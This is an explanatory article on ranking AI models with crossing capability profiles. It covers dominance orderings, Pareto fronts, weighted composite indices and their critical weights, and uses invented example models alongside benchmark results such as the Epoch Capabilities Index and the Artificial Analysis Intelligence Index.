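# Ranking AI models with different strengths: dominance orderings, weighted indices and item-response scales

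## What makes two AI models impossible to rank outright?

A ranking of AI models orders systems such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude by capability. Nearly all such rankings start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might contain a few hundred science questions, or several hundred faults in real software for the model to repair. Each benchmark gives one ranking, but the best model at one kind of work is often second or third at another. When the rankings differ in this way, the scores alone do not settle which model is more capable overall.

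Two models from 2026 show the problem. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of general capability fitted statistically to scores on dozens of benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on that scale and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Epoch also computes separate scores for mathematics and software engineering, aligned with the general scale so that a mathematics score of 170 means the results expected from a model with a general score of 170. Astra scored 170 on mathematics, a record, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Astra is therefore the better model overall, but a software company would still have a decent reason to prefer Fable.

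The successors of these two models also each lead on some tests. Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs its own benchmark tests, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on physics reasoning, factual knowledge and HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions from many disciplines. Astra is ahead on scientific research tasks done in a computer terminal, on building interactive 3D scenes (1318 to 1271, with human graders) and on robotics (79 to 75).

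Overall scores do not settle the ranking, because the order changes from one benchmark to another. Fable 5.2 has 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to the firm's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. GPT-6.2 Astra has about 62, since it gained five points over GPT-6 Astra, which had 57 when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the current version of the index in October. The index combines nine tests but excludes the 3D and robotics tests, so two of Astra's leads do not affect its score. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) find the opposite order on 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. Astra scores 19.3% and Fable 16.4%, though they call Astra bad at software engineering.

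### Profiles and orders

A capability profile is a model's list of scores, one for each capability tested. Two profiles cross when each model scores higher than the other on at least one capability. Epoch AI compares the profiles of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released a few weeks earlier. GPT-5.2 scored 32% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, while Opus scored 5%. GPT-5.2 also led on graduate-level science questions, 91% to 86%. Opus led on repairing real software, 77% to 74%, and on short factual questions, 46% to 37%. The profiles therefore cross, even though GPT-5.2 scores three points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

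In mathematics, a total order ranks every pair of items, as ordering people by height does. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked. For example, "is an ancestor of" is a partial order that places a grandmother before her grandson but leaves two cousins unranked, and learning more about the family would not change that. Both kinds of order are transitive, which means that if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, then X ranks above Z.

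If one model ranks above another only when it does at least as well on everything and better on something, then two models that each do better than the other on something are incomparable. To turn this partial order into a total one, somebody has to add a rule about which capabilities matter and how much, because benchmark scores don't determine that.

### Noise, gaps and real differences

Some pairs of models can't be ranked because their scores are too noisy, rather than because the models have different strengths. Suppose a model would correctly answer a fraction p of all possible questions of some kind. Its score on n such questions, drawn at random, has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of √(p(1−p)/n). If p is 0.6, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points with 100 questions, and halving it takes 400 questions.

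In Epoch AI's figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 on science questions, 93% to 91%, and GPT-5.2 leads on software repair, 74% to 73%, so neither model leads on both. But the science test has 198 questions, so Gemini's lead is about four questions, and GPT-5.2's lead is roughly five repairs in 500. These leads are too small to conclude that the two models have different strengths.

General scores have the same weakness. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro an ECI of 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is likely but not certain. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first. Epoch then switched to a Bayesian method that gives a probability for each comparison. Using this method, Bogaart, Mantell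 and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Fable 5.1.

The scores also change after publication. Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so results for new models can shift the scores of old ones. Fable 5.1 rose from 164 to 166 by late October, and GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 by November. A reader could therefore compare Fable's later score with Astra's earlier one and find them tied at 166.

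Other pairs can't be ranked because scores are missing. Gemini 3 Pro has no entry on that GPT-5.2 page for mathematics, chess puzzles or short factual questions, and the two models share results on only two of the benchmarks listed. Even if Gemini had won on both by a wide margin, a bad result in mathematics could still have made the profiles cross. To deal with gaps, Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks for a general score. For a mathematics or software score, it requires at least two results in that field between 5% and 95%, because scores near either end are poor measures of ability. The gaps also aren't random, because developers choose which results to publish and may pick the flattering ones. Epoch tries to offset this with its own tests and results from independent leaderboards.

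A missing result can also look like a low score. Some models refuse tasks in biology or cybersecurity, or have safety filters that block them, which lowers the totals of both Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the main GDPx leaderboard. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second leaderboard that omits biology, cybersecurity and alignment and gives partial credit in some other fields. They consider both versions defensible. They rate Google's Gemini 4 Neon best at biology, but suspect it leads because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often. If they are right, the biology results show which model will help with biology, but not which is most capable. That may be enough for a buyer, but it tells someone worried about what a model could do with its filters removed almost nothing.

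More questions and test runs will reduce the noise, and running the missing tests will fill the gaps, but a true difference in strengths will remain and become clearer with more data. On its own, Fable 5.1's three-point lead in software engineering could be partly luck, but it fits a long pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares Claude models with their own general scores and finds that they do better than expected on software in most generations, including recent ones. Noise would not produce such a consistent result. The shortfall in mathematics looks less durable, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

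Epoch's 99% for Astra over Fable 5.1 is consistent with this, because it is the probability that Astra is higher on the general scale. One can be almost sure of that and equally sure that Fable is better at software.

### Four invented models

Real scores have all these problems at once, so an artificial case is easier to reason about. Suppose four models, A to D, have taken the same tests, no scores are missing and every score is exact. Each score is the percentage of tasks in a field that the model completes.

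| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 80 | 60 | 50 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 58 | 45 | 45 |
| D | 40 | 50 | 75 | 35 |

Neither A nor B ranks above the other outright, because A leads by 20 points in both coding and cybersecurity, while B leads by 25 in mathematics and 5 in biology. D has the lowest score in coding, cybersecurity and mathematics but the highest in biology, 20 points above B. A higher score here means only that a model can do more, which may be a reason for worry in biology and cybersecurity.

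A's leads add up to 40 points and B's to 30, but that makes A the winner only if a point of coding is worth exactly a point of mathematics, and nothing in the table supports that. Whether such a sum means anything depends on the kind of scale. On an ordinal scale only the order carries information, as with finishing places in a race, where first and second may be a second apart or an hour. On an interval scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius, where 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Epoch AI intends the ECI to be an interval scale, and fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory a ten-point step is equally impressive anywhere on it, though it makes no sense to call a model at 166 about 1% more capable than one at 164. Benchmark percentages are harder to treat as an interval scale. Near 0%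 and 100%, models of very different ability get almost the same score, so a rise from 50 to 60 need not be the same improvement as a rise from 85 to 95. The claim that A and B cross avoids this problem because it uses only the order within each column, and would hold under any rescaling that kept that order.

### Decisions that need an ordering

A buyer often doesn't need an outright ranking of two models. Someone who wants a model for one job can compare scores on that kind of work, and then prices. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index, but Astra cost $3.26 a task and Fable $7.63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks but expects no noticeable improvement over Opus 5.5 on most others. Even a top-ranked model may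 not be able to do the job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

Measuring overall progress over time requires a single scale that includes every model and on which differences between scores are meaningful. For example, Epoch AI reports that the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that feature. An overall rate like this can't be calculated from a set of separate scores on which each model is ahead in some areas and behind in others.

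Decisions about safeguards often depend on comparing a model with a fixed threshold, not with another model. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and said that this creates a need for stronger safeguards. It didn't need to know whether Astra beats Fable to reach that conclusion. An overall ranking could even delay safety checks because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI while being very capable in its own field. D is such a model, and a regulator working down a general ranking would probably reach it late, although it is the one to check first for biological risk.

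Rules that apply only to "frontier" models also require a way to rank them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the company's "new frontier model". That is harmless as a product description, but company policies and laws also attach duties to the word, so somebody has to decide which models it covers. A model that led on every capability would clearly be covered. In the table, however, A leads on coding and cybersecurity, B on mathematics, and D only on biology. If a rule covers "the most capable models", its drafters must choose an ordering before anyone can tell whether it covers D.

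## When is one model better than another on every capability?

Ranking models by dominance avoids nearly every argument about which capabilities matter most. One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every capability and higher on at least one. In the table of four invented models, A dominates C, with leads of 25 points in coding, 2 in mathematics, 5 in biology and 25 in cybersecurity. B also dominates C, with leads of 5, 27, 10 and 5 points in the same order. In the other four pairs, A with B and D with each of the others, each model scores higher than the other on at least one capability.

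The Pareto front is the set of models that no other model in the comparison dominates. In the table, these are A, B and D. D is on the front because it is the best at biology, even though C, which isn't on the front, beats it in coding, mathematics and cybersecurity. A model can therefore be on the front without being strong all round.

### What people have to agree on

Amartya Sen's *The Standard of Living* (1985) uses the same rule to compare how well people live. A life with more of one valued thing and no less of any other ranks higher, and Sen calls the resulting ranking the "dominance partial ordering". Economists know the rule best from the Pareto principle, which ranks one state of society above another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Critics of that principle, including Sen, objected that it counts only people's utilities, but they did not dispute using the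 rule to rank states once people agree on what to count.

With AI models, too, the only way to object to a dominance ranking is to object to the list of criteria. For example, a buyer might want to add price, which would put C on the front if C were the cheapest of the four.

People also have to agree on whether higher or lower scores are better. Sen notes in a footnote that bad things are easy to handle, since a decrease can count as an improvement, but that things people value in some cases and dislike in others are a real difficulty. Cybersecurity scores have this problem because someone buying a tool to protect a network wants a high score, while someone worried about misuse may want a low one. If lower scores in biology and cybersecurity counted as better, all six pairs in the table would cross and all four models would be on the front. Sen thinks one can often avoid the problem by looking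 at what people ultimately want the thing for. Splitting cybersecurity into repairing systems and attacking them might help a little, though both require many of the same skills.

Dominance doesn't require weights or a common scale. Like crossing, it depends only on the order within each column, so any rescaling that keeps that order leaves it unchanged. If we replace the scores with ranks, A is first, second, third and first in the four columns, and C is third, third, fourth and third, so A still dominates C. The drawback is that the size of a lead makes no difference. If C had scored 61 in mathematics instead of 58, A would no longer dominate it, despite leading by 25 points in both coding and cybersecurity.

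### Long lists rank few pairs

The main weakness of dominance is that it leaves most pairs of models unranked when the list of capabilities is long. If two models never tie, each is equally likely to lead on any capability, and leads on different capabilities are independent, then the first model leads on all m capabilities with probability 2^(−m). The second has the same chance, so one of them dominates the other with probability 2 × 2^(−m) = 2^(1−m). That is 1/8 for four capabilities, about 0.2% for ten and about two in a million for twenty. Dominance is more common than this among real models because their capabilities are correlated.

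Adding a capability can't rank two models that were incomparable before. If A leads B on one capability and B leads A on another, both leads remain. But a new capability can break dominance. If the table gained a translation test on which C came first, neither A nor B would dominate C any longer. Adding a capability can put more models on the front, and it removes a model only if that model had the same scores as another and does worse on the new test. A developer whose model is off the front therefore has a reason to look for a benchmark that the model wins, though the reason would disappear if a law attached duties to being on the front.

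### Every weighting at once

Dominance also has an exact connection with weighted averages. Give each capability a weight, with no weight negative and all of them adding up to 1. If a₁ to aₘ are A's scores and b₁ to bₘ are B's, A's weighted average minus B's is

w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₘ(aₘ − bₘ).

If A is at least as high as B on every capability, no bracket is negative, so the total isn't negative for any weights. If A is lower on even one capability, putting all the weight on that capability makes the total negative, so B has the higher average. A's weighted average is therefore at least as high as B's for every set of weights exactly when A is at least as high as B on every capability.

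B can still come top under a more sensible index that doesn't put all the weight on one test. Its lead on mathematics, its best capability, is a fixed amount, so B wins if the weights on the other capabilities are small enough. In the table they don't have to be very small. If the other three capabilities split the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once mathematics has more than 32% of the total. D needs more than about 54% on biology to come top.

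A model can be on the front without being the best at any set of weights. Suppose there are two capabilities, and that X scores 90 and 10, Y scores 10 and 90, and Z scores 45 on both. Z is on the front because X and Y each score 10 on a capability where Z scores 45, so neither dominates it. But Z's weighted average is always 45, and at any weights the better of X and Y averages at least 50.

Z is still the only option for someone who needs at least 40 on both capabilities. Whether it can top a weighted average depends on the scale. Taking the square root of every score keeps the models in the same order on each capability, and so leaves the front unchanged, but at equal weights Z now averages 6.7 and the other two 6.3. Discarding Z because it never tops a weighted average therefore assumes that the original scores are on the right scale.

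### Ranges of weights

Sen expects dominance alone to leave many comparisons open, and thinks people then have to judge how much each thing matters. That judgement can be rough. Bellanca and Biggeri (2013), in *Capabilities and Human Dilemmas*, quote an example from Sen's later work in which different views make one good worth a half, a third, a quarter or a fifth as much as another. The first good is worth at most half as much as the second on all these views, which is enough to rank one unit of the first and two of the second above two of the first and one of the second, though neither bundle dominates the other.

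The same approach ranks A and B. Suppose a committee can't settle on weights but agrees that neither mathematics nor biology should count for more than a quarter of the total. Coding and cybersecurity then have at least half the weight between them. A leads B by 20 points on each, which adds at least 10 points to A's side of the comparison. B's leads of 25 and 5 points add at most 7.5 to the other side. So A ranks above B at every permitted weighting, and a similar calculation puts both of them above D. (The gap between two weighted averages is a linear function of the weights, so it is enough to check the most extreme weightings allowed.)

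C and D remain unranked. At equal weights C is ahead, 50.75 to 50. But the committee's rule also allows no weight on coding, half on cybersecurity and a quarter on each of the others, and with those weights D is ahead by half a point. Narrowing the range of allowed weights further would settle the order. Bellanca and Biggeri report Sen's finding that a ranking usually becomes complete well before only one set of weights is left. The drawback is that the committee must put the tests on a common scale, since "a quarter of the weight" has no fixed meaning without one.

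Even an incomplete ranking can support a choice. Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which no other option beats. Under dominance alone, A, B and D are all maximal and none is optimal. Picking a maximal option is still reasonable, just as a donkey that can't rank two sacks of oats should eat from one of them rather than starve.

### Noisy scores

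The comparisons so far assume exact scores. When scores are estimated from a sample of questions, a model can easily lose its dominance by chance, because it only has to fall behind on one capability. A leads C by only 2 points in mathematics. If each model had answered a separate set of 100 questions, the standard error of that lead would be about 7 points, and C would score higher roughly a third of the time, ending A's dominance over it. Each model would have to answer about 4,800 questions for the lead to be twice its standard error.

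The strict remedy is to test every capability separately and declare dominance only if A is significantly ahead on all of them. If each test has a 5% risk of a false positive, the risk of wrongly declaring dominance is also at most 5%, however many tests there are. This is because a model that isn't really ahead everywhere could pass at least one of the tests only by luck. But the rule also makes real dominance hard to establish. Suppose A is ahead on every capability and has an 80% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, A has a 41% chance of passing all of them when there are four, and an 11% chance when there are ten.

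Another option is to ignore small deficits, for example by saying that one model dominates another if it is never more than five points behind and is more than five ahead on at least one capability. This rule can produce cycles. Suppose P scores 50, 54 and 58 on three capabilities, Q scores 58, 50 and 54, and R scores 54, 58 and 50. Q is 8 points ahead of P on the first capability and only 4 behind on the others, so Q dominates P. In the same way, R dominates Q and P dominates R, so the rule cannot rank the three models. Grouping scores into five-point bands before comparing them prevents cycles, but it treats 59 and 60 as different and 60 and 64 as the same.

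*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more careful method, which also uses the spread of each system's results across many tests. It was developed for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The method builds on ordinary stochastic dominance, where one system ranks above another if its expected value is at least as high however scores are valued, as long as higher scores are worth more. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose E scores 50 on both of two tests, while F scores 40 and 70. F has the higher average, but someone who cared a lot about the difference between 40 and 50 and very little about the difference between 50 and 70 would prefer E, so neither dominates.

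Generalised stochastic dominance excludes valuations like that one when differences between scores are meaningful. The 20-point step from 50 to 70 must then be worth at least as much as the 10-point step from 40 to 50, so F's expected value is at least as high as E's, and F dominates. With several criteria, Jansen and colleagues compare two steps only if one is at least as large as the other on every criterion where differences are meaningful, so they need no weights. Criteria that give only an order, such as ratings by human judges, contribute only that order.

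To check whether F dominates E, a linear program finds the permitted valuation that is worst for F. F dominates if it is no worse than E even under that valuation. A permutation test then repeatedly shuffles the results between the two systems to show how often chance alone would produce so strong a result. Jansen and colleagues also include a tolerance setting, δ, the smallest difference in value that counts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising δ ranks more pairs and never undoes a ranking made at a lower setting. Unlike the five-point margin, δ keeps the order transitive. Adding or removing other systems doesn't change whether F dominates E.

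A later paper, *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, replaces the Pareto front with the set of systems that no other system dominates in this generalised sense. Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, used it to compare human writing with five decoding strategies (rules for choosing a language model's next word). For each of 50 prompts, they collected one human continuation and five from the model Qwen 2.5-7B. Two of the researchers rated the 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and an automatic measure supplied a third score. Human writing belongs on the front if none of the five strategies dominates it, and the test ruled out dominance by each one at the 5% level.

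That means only that no strategy was better across the board. The result was also fragile, since it remained significant if one of the 50 prompts came from some other, arbitrary source, but not if two did. Fifty prompts are few for an AI benchmark, but the example shows that a claim about a front can require a lot of evidence even with only six competitors.

### Finding the front from votes

Some scores come from people's preferences. On arena sites, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Votes are slow to collect, so it is wasteful to gather more for models whose status is already clear. In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) designed a method that finds the front with fewer votes. They use a stricter definition of dominance, which excludes a model from the front only if some other model scores higher on every objective.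 A tie on any objective therefore prevents one model from dominating another. They argue that a user who cares only about the tied objective has no reason to reject either model.

The method assumes that each model has a hidden score θ on each objective, and that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))), the Bradley–Terry formula. It estimates each model's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent on each objective, not the hidden scores themselves. A higher hidden score always means a higher chance of winning, so this is another rescaling that keeps the order, and the front stays the same.

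Voting takes place in rounds. Every model starts undecided, and in each round the undecided models face random opponents from the full list on every objective. The algorithm then picks the model whose status is clearest. If the margin is large compared with the remaining error, it permanently places that model on or off the front, then repeats this with the others. When no remaining case is clear enough, it starts a new round, which roughly quadruples the total number of votes per undecided model. Most of the votes therefore go to the difficult cases.

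If users accept a 5% risk of error, the method returns exactly the right front with probability at least 95%, provided that no model's status rests on an exact tie. The number of votes needed rises with the number of objectives and with 1/gap² for each model, where the gap measures how clear the model's status is, so halving a model's gap roughly quadruples the votes it needs. Shan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same guarantee can reduce the number of votes by more than logarithmic factors.

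They tried the method on three sets of stored votes.

| Votes on | Models | Objectives | Models on the front |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General chat | 35 | 5 | 3 |
| Web search | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Images | 12 | 8 | 3 |

Only three of the 35 chat models are on the front, whereas about 21 would be expected if the five objectives were unrelated. Dominance can therefore rank far more pairs than the formula for independent capabilities suggests, at least when the scores come from votes.

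The new method and three simpler ones found the correct front in all 100 trials on each dataset, but the simpler ones needed between 1.2 and 301 times as many votes. A front counted as correct if it matched the one calculated from the stored votes, and the trials drew their votes from the same store. The results are good evidence that the new method needs fewer votes, but they don't show whether a new group of users would produce the same front. The trials also excluded ties and "both bad" votes, and Shan and colleagues don't know how sensitive the front is to how prompts are sorted into objectives.

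### Fronts as leaderboard ranks

A front only separates the models on it from the rest, but finding fronts repeatedly produces a full leaderboard. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) give first place to every system on the front, remove those systems, give second place to the front of what remains, and continue until every system has a rank. Like dominance, this procedure uses no weights, and rescaling the scores doesn't affect it.

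In the table, A, B and D share first place and C is second. But C and D are incomparable, and C is better on three of the four capabilities. D ranks higher only because A and B dominate C but not D. Without A and B, C and D would share first place. Ranking by successive fronts therefore orders some pairs that dominance leaves unordered, and that order depends on which other models are included.

Schuff and colleagues tried the idea on 15 systems for HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. Ten were real, and the researchers constructed the other five as extreme cases. Automatic scores gave seven fronts, with the reference answers alone in first place. Six measures from human users, including usability, mental effort and completion time, gave only three fronts, with eight systems sharing first place. One of the eight was 63rd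 on the official leaderboard. Another was a constructed system that gave random answers alongside the correct supporting sentences. A leaderboard that puts random answers in joint first place is hard to defend, though Schuff and colleagues consider several winners acceptable in principle. They warn that with many scores and few systems, all the systems can end up on a single front, and they recommend adding scores only as the number of systems grows.

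They also acknowledge that a developer can get a model onto the first front by improving a single score. C would only need to raise its biology score from 45 to 56 for neither A nor B to dominate it. They reply that a remarkable system would create a new front. To do that, it would have to dominate every model on the old front, which is rare when there are many capabilities.

Publishing fronts can also make the benchmark itself less reliable. Developers who see their results, adjust their models and submit again may fit the test's particular questions. A leaderboard with one overall score can limit this by announcing only new records, since most submissions then reveal little. This helps less when many weightings are permitted, because far more submissions are the best under at least one of them. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, calculate how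 large a test must be to report the best score accurately at any weighting. For a fixed number of capabilities, the required size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of capabilities is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the required size grows with the square root of the number of submissions. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100, though constant factors also affect the required size.

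Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with between five and ten criteria. They submitted thousands of random routers, each of which sent each prompt to one of two models, and combined them by majority vote using only what the leaderboard revealed. They counted a false winner whenever the combined router came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones. This happened in 49% of trials when the leaderboard revealed only new records on the average score, and in 95% when it revealed the profile of every router that no earlier submission dominated. On HELM Lite alone, the rate rose from under 1% to 99%. These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development produces false winners.

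## What does a weighted index decide when profiles cross?

A weighted index turns each model's scores into a single number, so it can rank every pair, including those that dominance leaves unranked. The standard manual for building one is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote mainly for rankings of countries. Its main steps are to choose the components, put them on a common scale, weight and combine them, and then check how far the ranking depends on those choices.

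The scores in the invented table are all percentages of tasks completed, so the simplest index averages the four columns. A gets 65, B 62.5, C 50.75 and D 50. C ranks above D, even though D is on the Pareto front and C isn't. This can happen because C and D are incomparable. D leads C by 30 points in biology, but C's leads in the other three columns add up to 33.

### Trade-off rates

If x₁ to xₘ are a model's scores, and w₁ to wₘ are positive weights that add up to 1, the weighted arithmetic mean is

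M = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ.

Losing one point on capability j lowers a model's index score by wⱼ, and gaining one point on capability i raises it by wᵢ. The model therefore needs to gain wⱼ/wᵢ points on i to make up for each point lost on j. This trade-off rate is the same for every model, so with equal weights, a point of biology makes up for a point of coding whether the model scores 20 or 90 in coding.

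The weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores instead:

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₘ^wₘ.

The logarithm of a weighted geometric mean is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the scores. A small change in a score changes its logarithm by the change divided by the score, so the trade-off rate is (wⱼ/wᵢ) × (xᵢ/xⱼ), which differs from model to model. At equal weights, A would need 1.6 points of coding to make up for a point lost in biology (80/50), but D would need only about half a point (40/75). The geometric mean also lowers the scores of uneven profiles relative to even ones. It gives A 64.0, B 61.2, C 50.4 and D 47.9, so D, the most uneven of the four, falls further behind C. A model that scores 0 on any capability gets 0 overall.

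These rates can have unintended consequences. The United Nations' Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2010 it switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean to make it harder for countries to offset failure in one area with success in another. In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), Martin Ravallion worked out the new trade-off rates and found that the index now gave longer life much less weight in poor countries than in rich ones, which he doubted most users would notice. A poor country whose health system collapsed could still rise on the index with a little economic growth. This is partly because, in the formula above, a small gain in income makes up for a large loss elsewhere when income is low.

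### Putting scores on a common scale

Many indices first rescale each column with the formula (x − lowest)/(highest − lowest), so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Equal weights then give A 0.61, B 0.57, D 0.25 and C 0.22, so C and D have changed places.

The rescaling does this by changing the weights. Biology scores in the table span 30 points and coding scores span 40, so dividing by the range makes a point of biology worth a third more than a point of coding. The rescaled index ranks the models in the same order as an index of raw scores with about 22% of the weight on coding, 29% on biology and 25% on each of the others. Another common method, which subtracts the column's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, also puts D above C.

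Both methods make the ranking depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose a fifth model, E, scores 0 in coding and cybersecurity and 50 in the other two. Almost no one would use E, but including it lowers the bottom of the range in coding and cybersecurity, which shrinks A's leads there. A stays at 0.61 while B rises to 0.70 and takes first place. Fixed end points, such as 0% and 100%, prevent this, but someone has to choose them. Rescaling from lowest to highest also works badly with a geometric mean, which is 0 if any score is 0. Among the original four models, C would have a 0 in biology and D a 0 in everything else.

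### Critical weights

A critical weight is the weight at which two models change places. B leads A by 25 points on mathematics, while A has a net lead of 35 points across the other three capabilities. If mathematics has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, B is ahead when 25w exceeds 35(1 − w)/3, that is, when w exceeds 7/22, or about 31.8%. Equal weights give mathematics 25%, so a fairly small increase is enough to put B ahead.

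James Foster, Mark McGillivray and Suman Seth developed a more general test, which they applied to the Human Development Index and two other indices in *Composite Indices: Rank Robustness, Statistical Association, and Redundancy* (2013). It checks whether a ranking holds when a fraction r of the total weight is reassigned in any way and the rest keeps its original proportions. The worst case for the winner puts all of r on the capability where the loser leads by the most. If the winner's original lead is G and the loser's lead on that capability is L, the loser can't overtake as long as (1 − r)G is at least rL, so the ranking survives any reassignment up to r = G/(G + L).

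The table below gives this figure for each pair of the invented models, starting from equal weights. The last column shows how often the same model would win if every possible set of weights were equally likely.

| Pair, winner first | Lead at equal weights | Weight a critic can reassign | Weightings with the same winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and C | 14.25 | 100% | 100% |
| B and C | 11.75 | 100% | 100% |
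| A and D | 15 | 38% | 89% |
| B and D | 12.5 | 38% | 90% |
| A and B | 2.5 | 9% | 62% |
| C and D | 0.75 | 2% | 61% |

A's lead over D is only slightly larger than its lead over C, but A dominates C, so no weights can put C ahead of A. The third column is more useful to someone who roughly trusts the starting weights. The last column suits someone with no idea what the weights should be, though it counts a weighting with 95% on biology as just as reasonable as a nearly equal one.

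### The Artificial Analysis index

Version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from October 2026, is an arithmetic mean of nine tests in four categories. Each category has a quarter of the weight. Artificial Analysis published these leaders at its launch:

| Category | Test | Task | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
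| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks in a computer terminal | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks in a terminal | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
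| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| | HLE-Diamond | Hard questions in many fields | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Six different models lead at least one test, so the profiles at the top cross a great deal.

The firm says it aims to reflect real-world use. It also wants tests that still separate the best models and that developers can't easily train for. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) released an interim version that dropped a science test on which scores had reached their ceiling and gave more weight to tests with hidden questions, to prevent gaming. In version 5, tests with private questions or answers have 60% of the weight. These are sensible reasons for choosing tests, but they don't explain why FrontierCode should count three times as much as GDP.pdf.

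The weights imply trade-off rates that a user might well dispute. A model that loses one point on FrontierCode must gain three on GDP.pdf to make up for it. AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, calculated by comparing models' work in pairs, so the trade-off rate also depends on how the index converts them. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the conversion as (Elo − 500)/2000, with results limited to between 0 and 1. A gain of 100 Elo is therefore worth five percentage points on FrontierCode, which has the same 15% weight. With a divisor of 1,000, it would be worth ten percentage points at the same weights.

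Modest changes to the weights would have changed the leader in October. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 points and GPT-6 Astra 57. Astra led on both science tests, by 63% to 59% on Terminal-Bench-Science and 72% to 61% on CritPt. Its combined science score was 66.6, against 59.8 for Opus. To lead by a point overall, Opus must have been about 3.6 points ahead on the weighted average of the other three categories. If science has weight w and the other categories keep their proportions, Astra overtakes Opus when 6.8w exceeds 3.6(1 − w), which happens when w is about 35%. Because the firm rounds its totals, the critical weight could lie anywhere between 25% and 42%. The result is also approximate because Astra's CritPt score comes from a run at high effort, while its total is for maximum effort. Raising the weight of CritPt alone from 10% to about 18% would have a similar effect.

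Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place a day after the launch, with 59 points. Its lead depends on how the index handles guessing. The index gives 10% of its total weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing when the model doesn't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon guesses on 11% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and Opus on 50%. At a 5% weight, that difference of 39 percentage points accounts for almost two index points, which is more than Carbon's whole lead.

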